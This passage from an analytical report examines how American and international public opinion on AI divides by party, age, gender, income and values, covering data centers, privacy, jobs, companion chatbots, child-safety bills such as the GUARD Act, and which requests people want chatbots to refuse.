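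Age differences are less consistent on the question of pace. The Associated Press and NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 and over. Balara (2025) describes a Fox News survey in which eight in ten voters wanted AI developed carefully, with voters under 30 more likely to want this than those 65 and over. But in another Fox poll, reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, the oldest voters were more likely than the youngest to say that the use of AI was moving too fast. Young people may want AI developed carefully while being comfortable with the AI they already use.

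Neither party has yet persuaded the public that it would handle AI better. In Pew Research Center's July report on the midterms (2026), 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. The Associated Press and NORC found that about four in ten trusted neither, and that only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI. Polls that asked voters to choose between the parties produced different leaders. In September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. Two weeks later, in Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), independents sided with the Democrats on AI, and 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails.

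### Data centers and the midterms

Opposition to local data centers crossed party lines in the November 2026 elections, even though President Trump strongly supported building data centers and many Democratic candidates campaigned against them. Exit polls found that large majorities of voters, including most Republicans, did not want one in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Voters approved 40 of the 41 ballot measures that limited data centers, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

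Republican opposition to data centers rose from 39% in Annenberg's February–March survey to 54% in June and July, while Democratic opposition rose from 57% to 69%. Conservative Republicans had become less worried about AI in general as their president championed the industry, but Republicans moved away from his position on data centers.

The difference may be that a data center is a physical building near people's homes. In the August survey that Talking Points Memo describes, 28% of respondents raised environmental damage, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Only 13% mentioned distrust of AI or the industry. People can judge noise and bills without a politician's help, but few have much information to draw on when a pollster asks whether AI in general is good or bad.

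Opponents of data centers were more likely to support Democratic candidates for Congress, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. This cannot show that the issue changed votes, because people may have turned against both data centers and Republicans for some other reason.

### Privacy

Groups hardly differ about whether AI threatens privacy, which is evidence against the rival view that AI should revive old disputes over it. Fox News found in April 2026 that 63% of voters thought AI hurt people's privacy and 13% thought it helped. Of the 13 areas in Annenberg's surveys, privacy had the most pessimistic answers, with 69% expecting a negative impact and 6% a positive one. The parties differ by only 9 points, and large majorities of both are pessimistic.

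Experience with AI makes almost no difference to views on privacy either. Annenberg found that 69% of heavy users, who use AI nearly every day, expected it to harm privacy, as did 68% of people who had not used it in the past month. The groups differed more on education, where 31% of heavy users expected harm, compared with 49% of non-users.

This apparent consensus may not reflect considered opinions, because Annenberg asked about privacy only once. Answers this lopsided would look stable in a second interview even if people were guessing. To show whether people had thought about the question, Annenberg would need to correlate each person's answers across two interviews, as it did for AI's general impact.

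People who agree that AI threatens privacy may still disagree about specific cases. A parent may want a chatbot to report what a teenager tells it, and the teenager may object. An employer and an employee could disagree in the same way about an assistant that reads workplace messages. The survey questions about privacy in general do not cover these conflicts, and older divides over family authority and employers' power could still appear in them.

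### Jobs: party, education or occupation?

If disputes over AI follow older political divides, the pattern should be clearest on jobs, because conflict between workers and employers is one of Lipset and Rokkan's original cleavages. In Annenberg's February–March survey, 35% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans were worried that AI could cost them their job or reduce their hours. Among respondents who were working, the figures were about 48% and 31%.

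Part of this gap may come from people's jobs. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, used Gallup's survey panel of American workers to study who uses AI at work. In the first quarter of 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans reported frequent use. Among people with the same level of education, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Among those who also shared an occupation and industry, Republicans used AI more. Democrats more often work in jobs that AI affects and for employers who encourage its use.

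Bloom and Makridis conclude that the politics of AI has more to do with skills and occupations than with ideology. That counts against party as the source of the divide, but it does not make the divide new. Social divides start from differences in social position, such as education and occupation, and AI may be widening a political gap between graduates and non-graduates that is decades old.

Beliefs about losing a job to AI were the exception. Through 2025, Bloom and Makridis found no meaningful partisan difference in how likely workers thought this was. By early 2026 a gap of 4.2 points had opened, and differences in people's work did not explain it. The gap is small and recent, but it appeared at about the time Democrats overtook Republicans in Pew's series, so beliefs about AI may be starting to follow party even where experience with it does not.

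Income and education often divide Americans on AI more than party does. Quinnipiac University (2025) reported that people with lower incomes tended to see AI as a threat and people with higher incomes tended to see it as a benefit. Eom and colleagues found that 68% of people with household incomes of at least $200,000 supported industry funding for AI research, compared with 46% of those with incomes under $35,000. Support was 61% among graduates and 39% among people with no more than a high school education. The gap between parties was smaller, with support at 57% among Democrats and 53% among Republicans.

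These differences resemble class divisions, but nobody has organized people around them. A low-income Republican and a low-income Democrat may share a worry about AI while their parties compete over other issues.

People's expectations about how AI will affect workers also shape the policies they want. In the American and Canadian survey by Borwein and colleagues, which Dolan summarizes, people who thought companies would use AI to replace workers and save money favored policies that delay or prevent job losses, including bans on some systems. Those who expected AI to help workers do their jobs preferred retraining and education. The disagreement is partly factual, so evidence about AI's effect on employment could change people's views in a way it would not in a dispute about marriage.

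### How parties talk about AI and work

Political parties have begun to take sides on these questions, though they seldom discuss them. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, of which only 5,317 concerned AI and work. The share is growing, but even in 2026 it was only about one in 175.

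An AI model classified the speeches without being told the speaker's party, although a speech may reveal it. The researchers compared its decisions with 728 made by people. On the main set of 538 speeches, the model and the human coder agreed 97.8% of the time about whether a speech was relevant. They agreed somewhat less on the arguments it contained.

A speech could describe AI as a threat to workers, an opportunity, or both. Among speeches with a clear position, about nine in ten from radical-left parties described AI as a threat, and fewer than a third described it as an opportunity. Conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties described it as an opportunity in 80% to 86% of speeches and as a threat in about a third. Greens described AI as a threat more often than as an opportunity, and social democrats did both about equally.

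This ordering matches the familiar left–right dispute over business, which is good evidence that views on AI follow older divides. The policies were less familiar. Compensation for workers who lose out to technology, such as unemployment benefits or a basic income, made up just 2.3% of the policy responses in the speeches, although political economists had expected parties to argue over it. Support for adopting and investing in AI made up 55.2%, regulation and restriction 21.8%, and training 20.6%. Parties mostly disagreed about whether to restrict the technology, rather than about how to compensate workers. The largest topic in the case for regulation was copyright and protection for creative workers and the media, at 36.1%, while monitoring and management by algorithm accounted for only 13%.

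Radical-right parties are the clearest exception to the idea that parties speak for their voters' economic interests. Several earlier studies found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to support these parties, so the parties had a reason to campaign against AI. In parliament, though, they talked like the mainstream right about competitiveness and the danger of falling behind other countries. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that parties explain a new technology in the terms they already use. The radical right is used to talking about national strength but not workplace regulation.

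The old divide between parties carried over to AI, but the old link between parties and their voters sometimes did not. An exposed worker who votes for the radical right supports a party whose position on AI and work does not reflect that exposure. In Bartolini's terms, the conflict looks closer to a political divide than to a full cleavage.

Unions might be expected to provide that base, but it is too early to say that organized labor has taken a side. Social democrats, historically the main parties of organized labor, on balance favored adoption over restriction. British Labour speakers in 2025 acknowledged that AI would displace workers and emphasized skills and free training, while Germany's Die Linke called for public rules on how employers could use it. Parliamentary speeches are not direct evidence of what unions want, and Chueri and Törnberg leave the question of how unions influence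 the parties to future research.

Governing parties were also more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity, even when the researchers compared parties of the same family in the same country and year. Voters may likewise worry less about a powerful technology when their own party is in charge of it, which would be another explanation for the reversal in the United States. Democrats held the presidency from 2021 to 2024 and worried less about AI than Republicans did. Republicans have held it since January 2025, and by 2026 they were the less worried party.

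The American evidence for this is mixed. CBS News found that most Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI, while Republicans were divided. But in the Fox poll on pace, 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, a share that had been largely constant since 2023, under presidents of both parties. The clearest test will come when the presidency next changes parties. If the gap in Pew's series reverses again, it has more to do with who is in power than with any older dispute about technology.

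### Values in 24 countries

Values could matter more than party outside the United States. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, studied this with provisional data on 40,960 people in 24 countries from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. Of the 33,803 people who said AI was either good or bad for humanity, about 57% said it was good.

The researchers sorted respondents into 11 profiles based on their social position and their views on subjects such as religion, family, immigration and trust in institutions. They left AI out of the sorting because groups formed partly from opinions about AI would necessarily differ about it. Favorability ranged from 49.1% among the profile they call religious social traditionalists to 62.2% among secular individualists who value private choice.

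The other profiles do not support the religious divide suggested by that comparison. Three more religious or traditional groups were between 60% and 61% favorable, almost as high as the secular individualists, while a highly secular and socially liberal group, concentrated partly in Canada and Sweden, was at only 54.1%. Being religious is therefore a weak predictor of whether someone thinks AI is good for humanity.

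Differences between the profiles accounted for only 0.70% of the variation in people's answers, so almost all the disagreement was between people with similar values. The differences are larger than that percentage suggests, because even substantial gaps explain little of the variation in a yes-or-no answer. If Republicans and Democrats were equal in number, the 14-point gap that Pew found between them in 2021 would account for about 2% of the variation, and the 7-point gap in 2026 for about 0.5%. The value profiles therefore divide people only slightly, about as much as party did in the United States in 2026.

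The best predictor of favorable views on AI was the belief that science and technology make the world better, which was among the ten strongest predictors at least some of the time in every country. Other predictors varied so much that a model trained on 23 countries often did poorly on the one left out. Its average score was 0.654, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and it scored below 0.55 in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco. People in those four countries were on average the most favorable to AI, although their belief in the benefits of science was comparatively low.

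These results are preliminary. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and the researchers used AI tools extensively to write code and draft the text. When they rebuilt the profiles with different settings, many people changed groups, although differences between groups still explained only about 1% of the variation. The analysis also left out party support, so it cannot show whether opinion on AI had a partisan pattern in countries where parties have taken sides.

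Each person also answered only once, so it is unclear whether the question cuts across political divides or many people were guessing. Annenberg's repeated interviews suggest that guessing is not the main explanation in the United States. Guessing may be more common elsewhere, since 4,730 people in the 24 countries said they had never heard of AI.

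## Which groups disagree about companion chatbots?

Use of companion chatbots varies far more by age than by gender or education. In May 2026, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 4,031 internet-using American adults for Elon University. Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, counted 27% of them as companion users. The share was 36% among people aged 18 to 29 and 38% among those aged 30 to 49, but 17% among those aged 50 to 64 and 14% among those 65 and over. It was 30% for men and 24% for women, and between 24% and 31% at every level of education. Shares were also similar among White (26%), Black (31%) and Hispanic (32%) adults.

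The definition of a companion user was broad, covering purposes from romantic chat to amusement. Among companion users, 66% had used AI for entertainment in the past six months, but only 20% had used it for companionship when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. These last two groups are about 5% and 2% of internet-using adults.

Estimates of how many people use companion chatbots vary with the definition of use. In Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), 35% of adults had tried such an app, but only 8% called themselves frequent users. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that one in ten adults used chatbots for emotional support, and fewer for companionship. The age pattern was similar, with one in five adults under 30 having sought emotional support from a chatbot.

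### Why use is not opinion

Elon's figures alone do not show whether Democrats and Republicans use companions at the same rate. Democrats were 33% of companion users and Republicans were 32%. To get each party's rate of use, we would multiply its share of users by the overall rate (27%) and divide by its share of everyone surveyed, which Rainie and Husser's table of use does not include. If Democrats were 31% of the sample and Republicans 33%, the shares to which YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) weighted its respondents, the rates would be 29% and 26%, too close to show a party difference. If Democrats were 28% and Republicans 36%, the rates would be 32% and 24%. The party gap is probably small, because Gottfried and colleagues found almost no difference in overall chatbot use (50% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans).

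Even an exact usage rate would not measure opinion. People who talk to a chatbot every night may still want their children kept away from one, and people who would never try one may think other adults should be free to. In the survey on AI and cheating, people who had used companion apps were nearly twice as likely as other people to say that an AI romance could be cheating, so users were the less permissive group on that question.

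### Rules for children

Republicans and Democrats give almost the same answers about protecting children from chatbots. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin* reports a YouGov poll of 2,000 adults in 2025. The National Parents Union's *NPU Poll* (2026) covers 1,511 public school parents. The table gives the percentage in favor of each proposal, with a social media question from Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans support banning social media for kids under 16* (2026) for comparison.

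| Proposal | Democratic side | Republican side | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit chatbots that have sexual conversations with minors | 93 | 96 | Harris and Trump voters |
| Let families sue if an AI product contributed to serious harm to their child | 95 | 88 | Harris and Trump voters |
| Warn minors before showing content about violence, self-harm or abuse | 88 | 87 | Parents, by party lean |
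| Alert parents when a child asks about harmful or illegal behavior | 86 | 85 | Parents, by party lean |
| Let parents limit the topics a chatbot discusses with their child | 86 | 85 | Parents, by party lean |
| Require parental permission before a minor uses a chatbot | 81 | 80 | Parents, by party lean |
| Ban under-16s from social media | 54 | 59 | All adults, by party lean |

Age makes little difference either. In the Institute for Family Studies poll, more than 89% of every age group wanted to prohibit sexual chatbots for minors, including 92% of the youngest adults, who belong to the generations that use companions most.

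Both organizations campaign for such rules, and some of their questions were hard to answer without supporting them. The Institute for Family Studies asked whether Congress should prioritize protecting children from "addiction, sexual exploitation, and suicide" or stopping state laws that could burden tech companies. Only two of the 2,000 respondents said they didn't know. The questions put to parents covered chatbots in general, so the answers show little about views on whether a child should have an AI friend.

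Toscano and Stone asked about that directly in their survey for the same institute, and the answers were less certain. Asked whether chatbots can be good friends and companions for children, 48% of voters called the statement mostly or totally false, 8% called it mostly or totally true, 26% were unsure, and 19% were not familiar with AI companions. In a separate question, 63% opposed children having AI friends, 30% thought it was all right if the AI didn't replace human friends, and 7% saw AI friends as a solution to childhood loneliness. Those three answers add up to 100%, so voters unfamiliar with AI companions apparently chose one too.

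These voters' opinions may not be firm. Nearly half had no view on whether an AI friend could be good for a child, yet they took a position on whether children should have one. Some of the opposition is also conditional, since the 63% includes voters who would allow exceptions. They seem to make up 23% of the whole sample, which would leave about 40% opposed in every case. None of these polls interviewed the same people about companions twice, so it is unclear how many would give the same answer a few months later.

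### Rules for adults

Opinion is more divided when a question doesn't mention children. In February 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) asked 2,076 registered voters how concerned they were about chatbots designed to form romantic relationships with users. Of these voters, 39% were very concerned, 24% somewhat, 13% slightly and 15% not at all. The consultancy BABL AI reports that 61% of the same voters disagreed that technology companies should offer such chatbots, 43% of them strongly. Since the question about concern referred only to "users", some voters may have been thinking of teenagers. Voters who disapprove of these chatbots also may not want them banned.

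These figures are totals for all voters, so they don't show which groups disagree. Surveys that break down answers by group mostly asked people about their own interest in chatbot romance. In Verasight's *Few Americans would consider AI as a romantic partner* (2026), 92% of adults said they were unlikely to consider an AI partner. In YouGov's April poll, 13% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats said they already had a romantic relationship with a chatbot, or definitely or probably could have one. If attitudes to chatbot romance followed the old dispute over sexual morality, we might expect Republicans to be less willing than Democrats. But few people in either party were willing, and people's own interest in a chatbot partner is weak evidence of what they would allow others to do.

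Gender may matter more for opinion than for use. Gottfried and colleagues found that 68% of women and 58% of men thought AI was advancing too quickly, although men and women were equally likely to use chatbots for companionship. Women may well also want stricter rules for companions, but the Institute for Family Studies reported its results by vote, age and income, and the parents' poll gave results by party, so neither shows whether they do.

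Religion is the most important missing breakdown, because if these disputes follow existing social divides, churchgoers should be stricter than other people about chatbot partners. YouGov and Elon published their results by age, gender, race, education, income, region and party, but not by religion. A survey could test this by asking people whether companies should be allowed to offer romantic chatbots to adults and how often they go to church.

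### Who has taken sides

Republicans and Democrats in Congress have both supported restricting minors' access to companion chatbots. In October 2025, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban companion chatbots for anyone under 18. One other Republican and three other Democrats joined as sponsors. On April 30, 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22 to 0, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

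The bill defines an AI companion as a chatbot designed to simulate friendship, companionship, or interpersonal, emotional or therapeutic communication. Companies would have to verify users' ages and could face criminal fines of $250,000 per offense. Before the vote, senators limited the age checks to companion chatbots. They also dropped a requirement that chatbots remind users every 30 minutes that they are not human, but kept the requirement to disclose this at the start of each conversation.

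Other bills also have sponsors from both parties, but they treat parents differently. The SAFE KIDS Act, which the Republican John Curtis and the Democrat Adam Schiff introduced in June, aims to give parents more control (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026)). A bill by the Democrat Andy Kim and the Republican Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and prohibit chatbots from romantic interactions with children (News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026)). Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, voted for the GUARD Act in committee but proposed a rival bill based on family accounts that parents manage. People have long argued over whether the state should forbid a product to children or let their parents decide, and in this case the argument divides both parties.

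California's SB 243, which became law in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell people they are talking to an AI when they might think otherwise. It adds further duties when the operator knows the user is a minor. By June 2026, states were increasingly adopting their own safeguards for children and teenagers without a federal law, according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026). The GUARD Act would also require disclosure to all users but would ban companions only for minors.

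Outside Congress, organizations disagree about the GUARD Act. The Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, urged senators to reject it because of the risks of collecting identity documents on a large scale. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also objected on grounds of privacy and free expression, according to *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots* in The Western Journal, a conservative outlet. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an anti-pornography group, praised the vote. Organizations like these have had much the same conflict for years over websites and social media. Some supporters of the bill share the privacy concern, including Senator Alex Padilla, a Democrat, who voted for it but wanted changes to the age checks.

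Child-safety groups also disagree with some lawmakers about whether Congress or the states should make the rules. The National Parents Union opposed a House bill called the KIDS Act because it would override stronger state laws. In 2025, Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* described a coalition of 77 organizations against a federal ban on enforcing state AI laws. The group's poll found that 70% of voters, including 68% of Republicans, did not want Congress to block state regulation, because that could weaken protections for children.

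It is harder to tell where churches stand. Some religious media are sympathetic to regulation. *The Washington Stand*, a conservative Christian outlet, reported Toscano and Stone's survey under a headline about voters demanding rules (*As AI 'Nudify' Apps Proliferate*, 2026). Toscano and Stone tested a statement by Pope Leo, but it is about the moral duties of people who build AI and does not mention companions. Even a church with firm teaching on marriage may have no position on whether a widower should talk to a chatbot about his grief, or whether a teenager may have one as a friend.

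### A new question or an old consensus?

Much of the agreement on companion chatbots comes from an older agreement that adults must protect children from sexual abuse and self-harm. The committee that approved the GUARD Act heard from bereaved parents. Megan Garcia told senators that chatbots had "manipulated and sexually groomed" her son Sewell, who died by suicide at 14. Hawley said that a human who behaved that way would be in jail, according to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*. People can accept that argument without a theory of AI companionship because it only extends an existing rule to software.

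The politicians and policies also carry over from the debate about children and social media. Mark Warner, one of the GUARD Act's sponsors, had already introduced a bill to set a minimum age for social media and cosponsored the Kids Online Safety Act, according to Hampton Roads Messenger's *Warner Applauds Committee Passage of Bill Protecting Children from AI*. Blumenthal is a leading sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, which a Senate committee approved unanimously in August (Hagen 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The public supported similar rules before companion chatbots became a political issue. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 85% of adults favored requiring parental consent for minors' social media accounts, up from 81% in 2023.

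Support for restrictions weakens as questions move away from those old rules. More than nine in ten people would prohibit sexual chatbots for minors. About six in ten oppose AI friends for children, though many would allow exceptions, and about six in ten disapprove of romantic chatbots in general. The new question is whether a simulated friendship is bad in itself, even when nobody is abused or dies.

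Some supporters of the GUARD Act make that broader argument. A spokesperson for Blake Moore, the Republican who introduced the bill in the House, said that young people should not learn to see chatbots as equivalent to real human contact. If that is the reason for the ban, it may apply to a lonely 40-year-old as well as a 15-year-old. Republicans who distrust regulation and Democrats who care about sexual freedom could then have reason to object, while religious conservatives and critics of large technology companies might want the rules to go further.

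Jacobson and colleagues found that whether politicians divide over other AI bills can depend on how the problem is defined. So far, politicians have mostly defined the problem with companion chatbots as child protection. The unanimous vote is therefore good evidence of a settled view on abuse and self-harm, but weak evidence of one on companionship. A bill to restrict companion chatbots for adults would better test whether legislators and voters split as they have on divorce and pornography, or in some other way.

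### Users without a spokesperson

Organizations such as the National Parents Union, which claims more than 1,800 affiliated groups, represent parents in this debate. Children are represented mainly by their parents, who may want different things than they do, and the polls in the table surveyed only adults. In the National Parents Union's poll, 85% of parents wanted chatbots to alert them when a child asks about harmful or illegal behavior, but a teenager might stop asking for help if chatbots did this.

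Adults who rely on companion chatbots are in a weaker position. In press coverage, the main opponents of the GUARD Act were a trade association and a digital rights group. Both want fewer restrictions, as some users do, but software companies want to keep lonely users as customers and may not share those users' interest in becoming less lonely.

If companion users could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all, according to a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) and the Elon University Poll. Those who would miss it a lot are only about 6% of internet-using adults. Bartolini's point about groups that are easy to leave therefore applies to most users, but probably not to those who would miss AI a lot and have few friends to turn to instead.

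Isolated people are the clearest example. Among companion users with low sociability, 29% had used AI for companionship when lonely, compared with 15% of those with high sociability. So had 24% of companion users with household incomes under $50,000, compared with 15% of those with at least $100,000. Political parties may be especially unlikely to hear from companion users who turn to AI when lonely. Among companion users who leaned toward neither party, 29% had done so, compared with 18% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans. The group leaning toward neither party is small, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

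Disabled and grieving people may also depend on companion chatbots, but Rainie and Husser's tables do not identify them. Disabled people have established advocacy organizations that could take up the issue. Grieving people are less likely to have one, because people usually go through bereavement without joining a group. A blanket rule for adults could affect someone who talks to a chatbot because she can't easily leave the house or because her husband has died, even if no organization has asked her about it.

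Users also do not share an identity that would let one speak for the rest. When Rainie and Husser asked them to describe their relationship with AI, 45% called it just a tool and 17% said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidante. Asked separately whether they considered AI a friend, 31% said yes, so at least 14% of users called AI a friend in one answer and mainly a tool in the other during the same interview. In the written comments that the Imagining the Digital Future Center published, one user described AI as a "helpmate", while another said that anyone who thought it was more than algorithms and data was delusional and should get mental help.

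## Do groups disagree about what a chatbot should refuse?

Most Americans want AI tools to refuse dangerous requests. In April 2026, YouGov asked 1,082 adult citizens whether publicly available AI tools should be allowed to do various things, with each person answering about ten of 15 items. Large majorities would forbid instructions for making illegal drugs (86%), instructions for self-harm or encouragement of it (86%), hate speech against protected groups (85%) and instructions for making weapons (76%). No more than 7% would allow any one of these.

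People are less certain about advice. On investments and finance, 39% would let AI tools give advice, 34% would forbid it and 25% didn't know. For personalized legal advice, 27% would allow it, 45% would forbid it and 26% didn't know.

People were stricter about medical information than their own habits would suggest. Most respondents (54%) would forbid AI from giving it, even without a definitive diagnosis, and only 27% would allow it, yet 30% had already asked AI for health advice. Some people had probably not connected the rule with their own questions. Others may dislike the idea of taking medical advice from a chatbot and so think nobody should be able to. CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* found that Americans were comfortable leaving proofreading and online searches to AI but less comfortable with medical diagnoses, taxes and finances.

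YouGov's question also does not specify who would enforce the rule. One person may want a company to make its chatbot refuse a task, while another wants Congress to require the refusal, and both would answer that AI tools should not be allowed to do it.

### Which groups are stricter

YouGov had asked another sample of 1,133 adults about the same 15 items three months earlier, in *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026). Comparing the two surveys helps separate lasting gaps between groups from ones that arose by chance. The table covers ten of the items. The party gap is the percentage of Democrats who would forbid something minus the percentage of Republicans who would. The gender gap is women minus men, and the age gap is people aged 65 and over minus people under 30.

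| Forbid AI tools to... | All adults, April (%) | Party gap, Jan. | Party gap, April | Gender gap, Jan. | Gender gap, April | Age gap, Jan. | Age gap, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give instructions for illegal drugs | 86 | −2 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 10 |
| Generate hate speech | 85 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| Identify private people in images | 77 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 9 | 16 | 20 |
| Give instructions for weapons | 76 | 9 | 15 | 10 | 12 | 11 | 17 |
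| Make "undressed" images of real adults | 76 | 3 | 12 | 13 | 22 | 3 | 2 |
| Recommend how to vote | 73 | −4 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 17 | 22 |
| Give definitive medical diagnoses | 59 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 18 | −1 | 8 |
| Give medical information only | 54 | 6 | 14 | 16 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Give personalized legal advice | 45 | 3 | 13 | 13 | 11 | 10 | 2 |
| Advise on investments | 34 | 0 | 16 | 8 | 5 | −2 | −7 |

(With samples of this size, a party or gender gap of less than about 10 points, or an age gap of less than about 13, could easily be chance.)

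The most consistent differences were between men and women. Women were stricter on all 15 items in January and on 14 in April, when the two groups tied on sexually explicit content of children. The average gap was 10 points in January and 9 in April. The widest gap in April was on images that show real adults in underwear or bikinis, which 87% of women and 65% of men would forbid. Women are more likely to be the targets of such images, so this gap may reflect self-interest as much as values.

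Older people were also stricter than younger people, by about 10 points on average in both surveys. The widest age gap was on voting. 84% of people aged 65 and over would forbid AI tools from recommending how people should vote, compared with 62% of those under 30. On each item in January, between 4% and 7% of those under 30 chose "prefer not to say", compared with 1% or fewer of those 65 and over, which accounts for about 4 points of the age gap on a typical item. Age made little difference to opinions on images of undressed adults, and young people were, if anything, stricter than older people on investment advice.

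The party divide was the least steady of the three. On average, Democrats were stricter than Republicans by less than 3 points in January and by 8 points in April. In January, 36% of each party would have forbidden AI investment advice, but by April 41% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans would have. The gap was wider than 10 points in both surveys only for medical diagnoses. The parties' opinions of AI in general were also moving apart over this period, so people may have answered according to how warmly they felt about the technology. The shift could also be due to chance, because the investment gap grew by 16 points, only slightly more than random differences between two samples would often produce. If the dispute over investment advice came from a long-standing one over regulating finance, the gap should have been there in January too.

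Race is harder to judge, because YouGov did not publish April figures for Black respondents on these items and surveyed only 145 in January. In the January survey, 86% of both White and Black Americans would forbid hate speech, as would 78% of Hispanic Americans. The gaps were larger on voting recommendations, which 77% of White, 63% of Black and 65% of Hispanic Americans would forbid, and on investment advice, which 40%, 24% and 30% would forbid.

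The widest gap in April was by income. Among people with family incomes under $50,000, 65% would forbid AI tools from giving medical information, compared with 35% of those with $100,000 or more. People with higher incomes were also twice as likely to have asked AI for health advice (42% versus 21%). But in January the income gap on medical information was only 6 points, so no single figure from one survey deserves much weight.

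Most disagreement is between people in the same group. If two equal-sized groups differ by *g* on a yes-or-no question, group membership accounts for (*g*/2)² / *p*(1 − *p*) of the variation in answers, where *p* is the overall share saying yes. The 22-point gender gap on undressed images accounts for about 7% of the variation. The April party gap accounts for about 3% of the variation among Democrats and Republicans on investment advice and less than 1% on hate speech. Knowing someone's gender or party therefore helps little in predicting what they would have a chatbot refuse.

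### Agreeing on the rule, disagreeing on the case

Democrats and Republicans disagreed less about hate speech from AI tools than about social media moderation in YouGov's January survey, although hate speech is where the old dispute over free speech should be easiest to find. 92% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans would forbid hate speech from AI tools, a gap of 8 points. Asked whether the major social media platforms regulate content too strictly, about right or not strictly enough, 70% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said not strictly enough, a gap of 23 points.

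Democrats are stricter on both questions, as the old-divide view predicts, but the gap is much smaller for AI. Many Republicans treat AI and platforms differently. Since 36% of Republicans thought platforms were too strict or about right, and 84% would forbid AI hate speech, at least 20% must hold both opinions.

One reason may be that people lose something of their own when a platform deletes their social media post. If a chatbot declines to write an insult, the user can still write it. On this account, people apply the free-speech principle to human speakers but see a chatbot as a product, so the social media argument would apply only weakly to AI, even after they had thought about it.

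The other reason is that YouGov asked about a rule and left each person to imagine the cases. Few people say they favor hate speech, but many disagree about what counts as hate speech. Someone might ask a chatbot for an essay arguing that marriage is only for a man and a woman, a racist character's lines in a novel, or a joke about immigrants. Suppose that 90% of each party want chatbots to refuse hate speech, and that members of both parties judge the same ten requests. If Democrats typically find hate speech in six of them and Republicans in only three of those six, the parties would disagree about three of the ten requests, even though a poll about the rule would find no gap.

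The same problem may explain why the parties were 15 points apart in April on weapons but only 1 point apart on drugs. YouGov asked about "illegal drugs", and the word "illegal" is enough for most people to say a chatbot should refuse. But it asked only about "weapons", many of which Americans can legally own, so one person could be thinking of a homemade bomb and another of a hunting rifle. Republicans were less likely than Democrats to forbid weapons instructions (73% and 88%), but more of the remaining Republicans were unsure (15%) than would allow them (11%).

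Companies face this difficulty when they write instructions for their models. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. One of its principles is that a model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that people could interpret this principle in many ways and would therefore judge the same answers differently. A socialist and a libertarian could both support the principle and still disagree about whether it covers a request for propaganda.

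### "Woke AI" and the free-speech dispute

American politicians have argued more about political slant in chatbots' answers than about hate speech. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order on AI in the federal government, after saying Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models (Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025)). According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), agencies may buy only large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, that follow the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking models must be truthful and prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. Ideological neutrality means developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers.

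Hardly anyone would argue for untruthful or partisan chatbots, but people disagree about which answers are. Trump's order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as among the most pervasive and destructive of the ideologies that can distort AI. If a user asks why Black families in the United States have less wealth than White families, and the chatbot mentions past discrimination in housing, a Democrat may consider the answer historically accurate, as the order's first principle requires. A Republican may consider it an example of the ideology that the second principle rules out.

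The order is a good example of an elite cue. It came about six months before YouGov's January survey, so any effect on Republicans should have appeared by then. But the survey cannot measure that effect, because no earlier survey asked the same questions, and the order does not mention what chatbots should refuse. At most, the survey shows that 84% of Republicans wanted AI tools to refuse hate speech even after their president had attacked "woke" AI.

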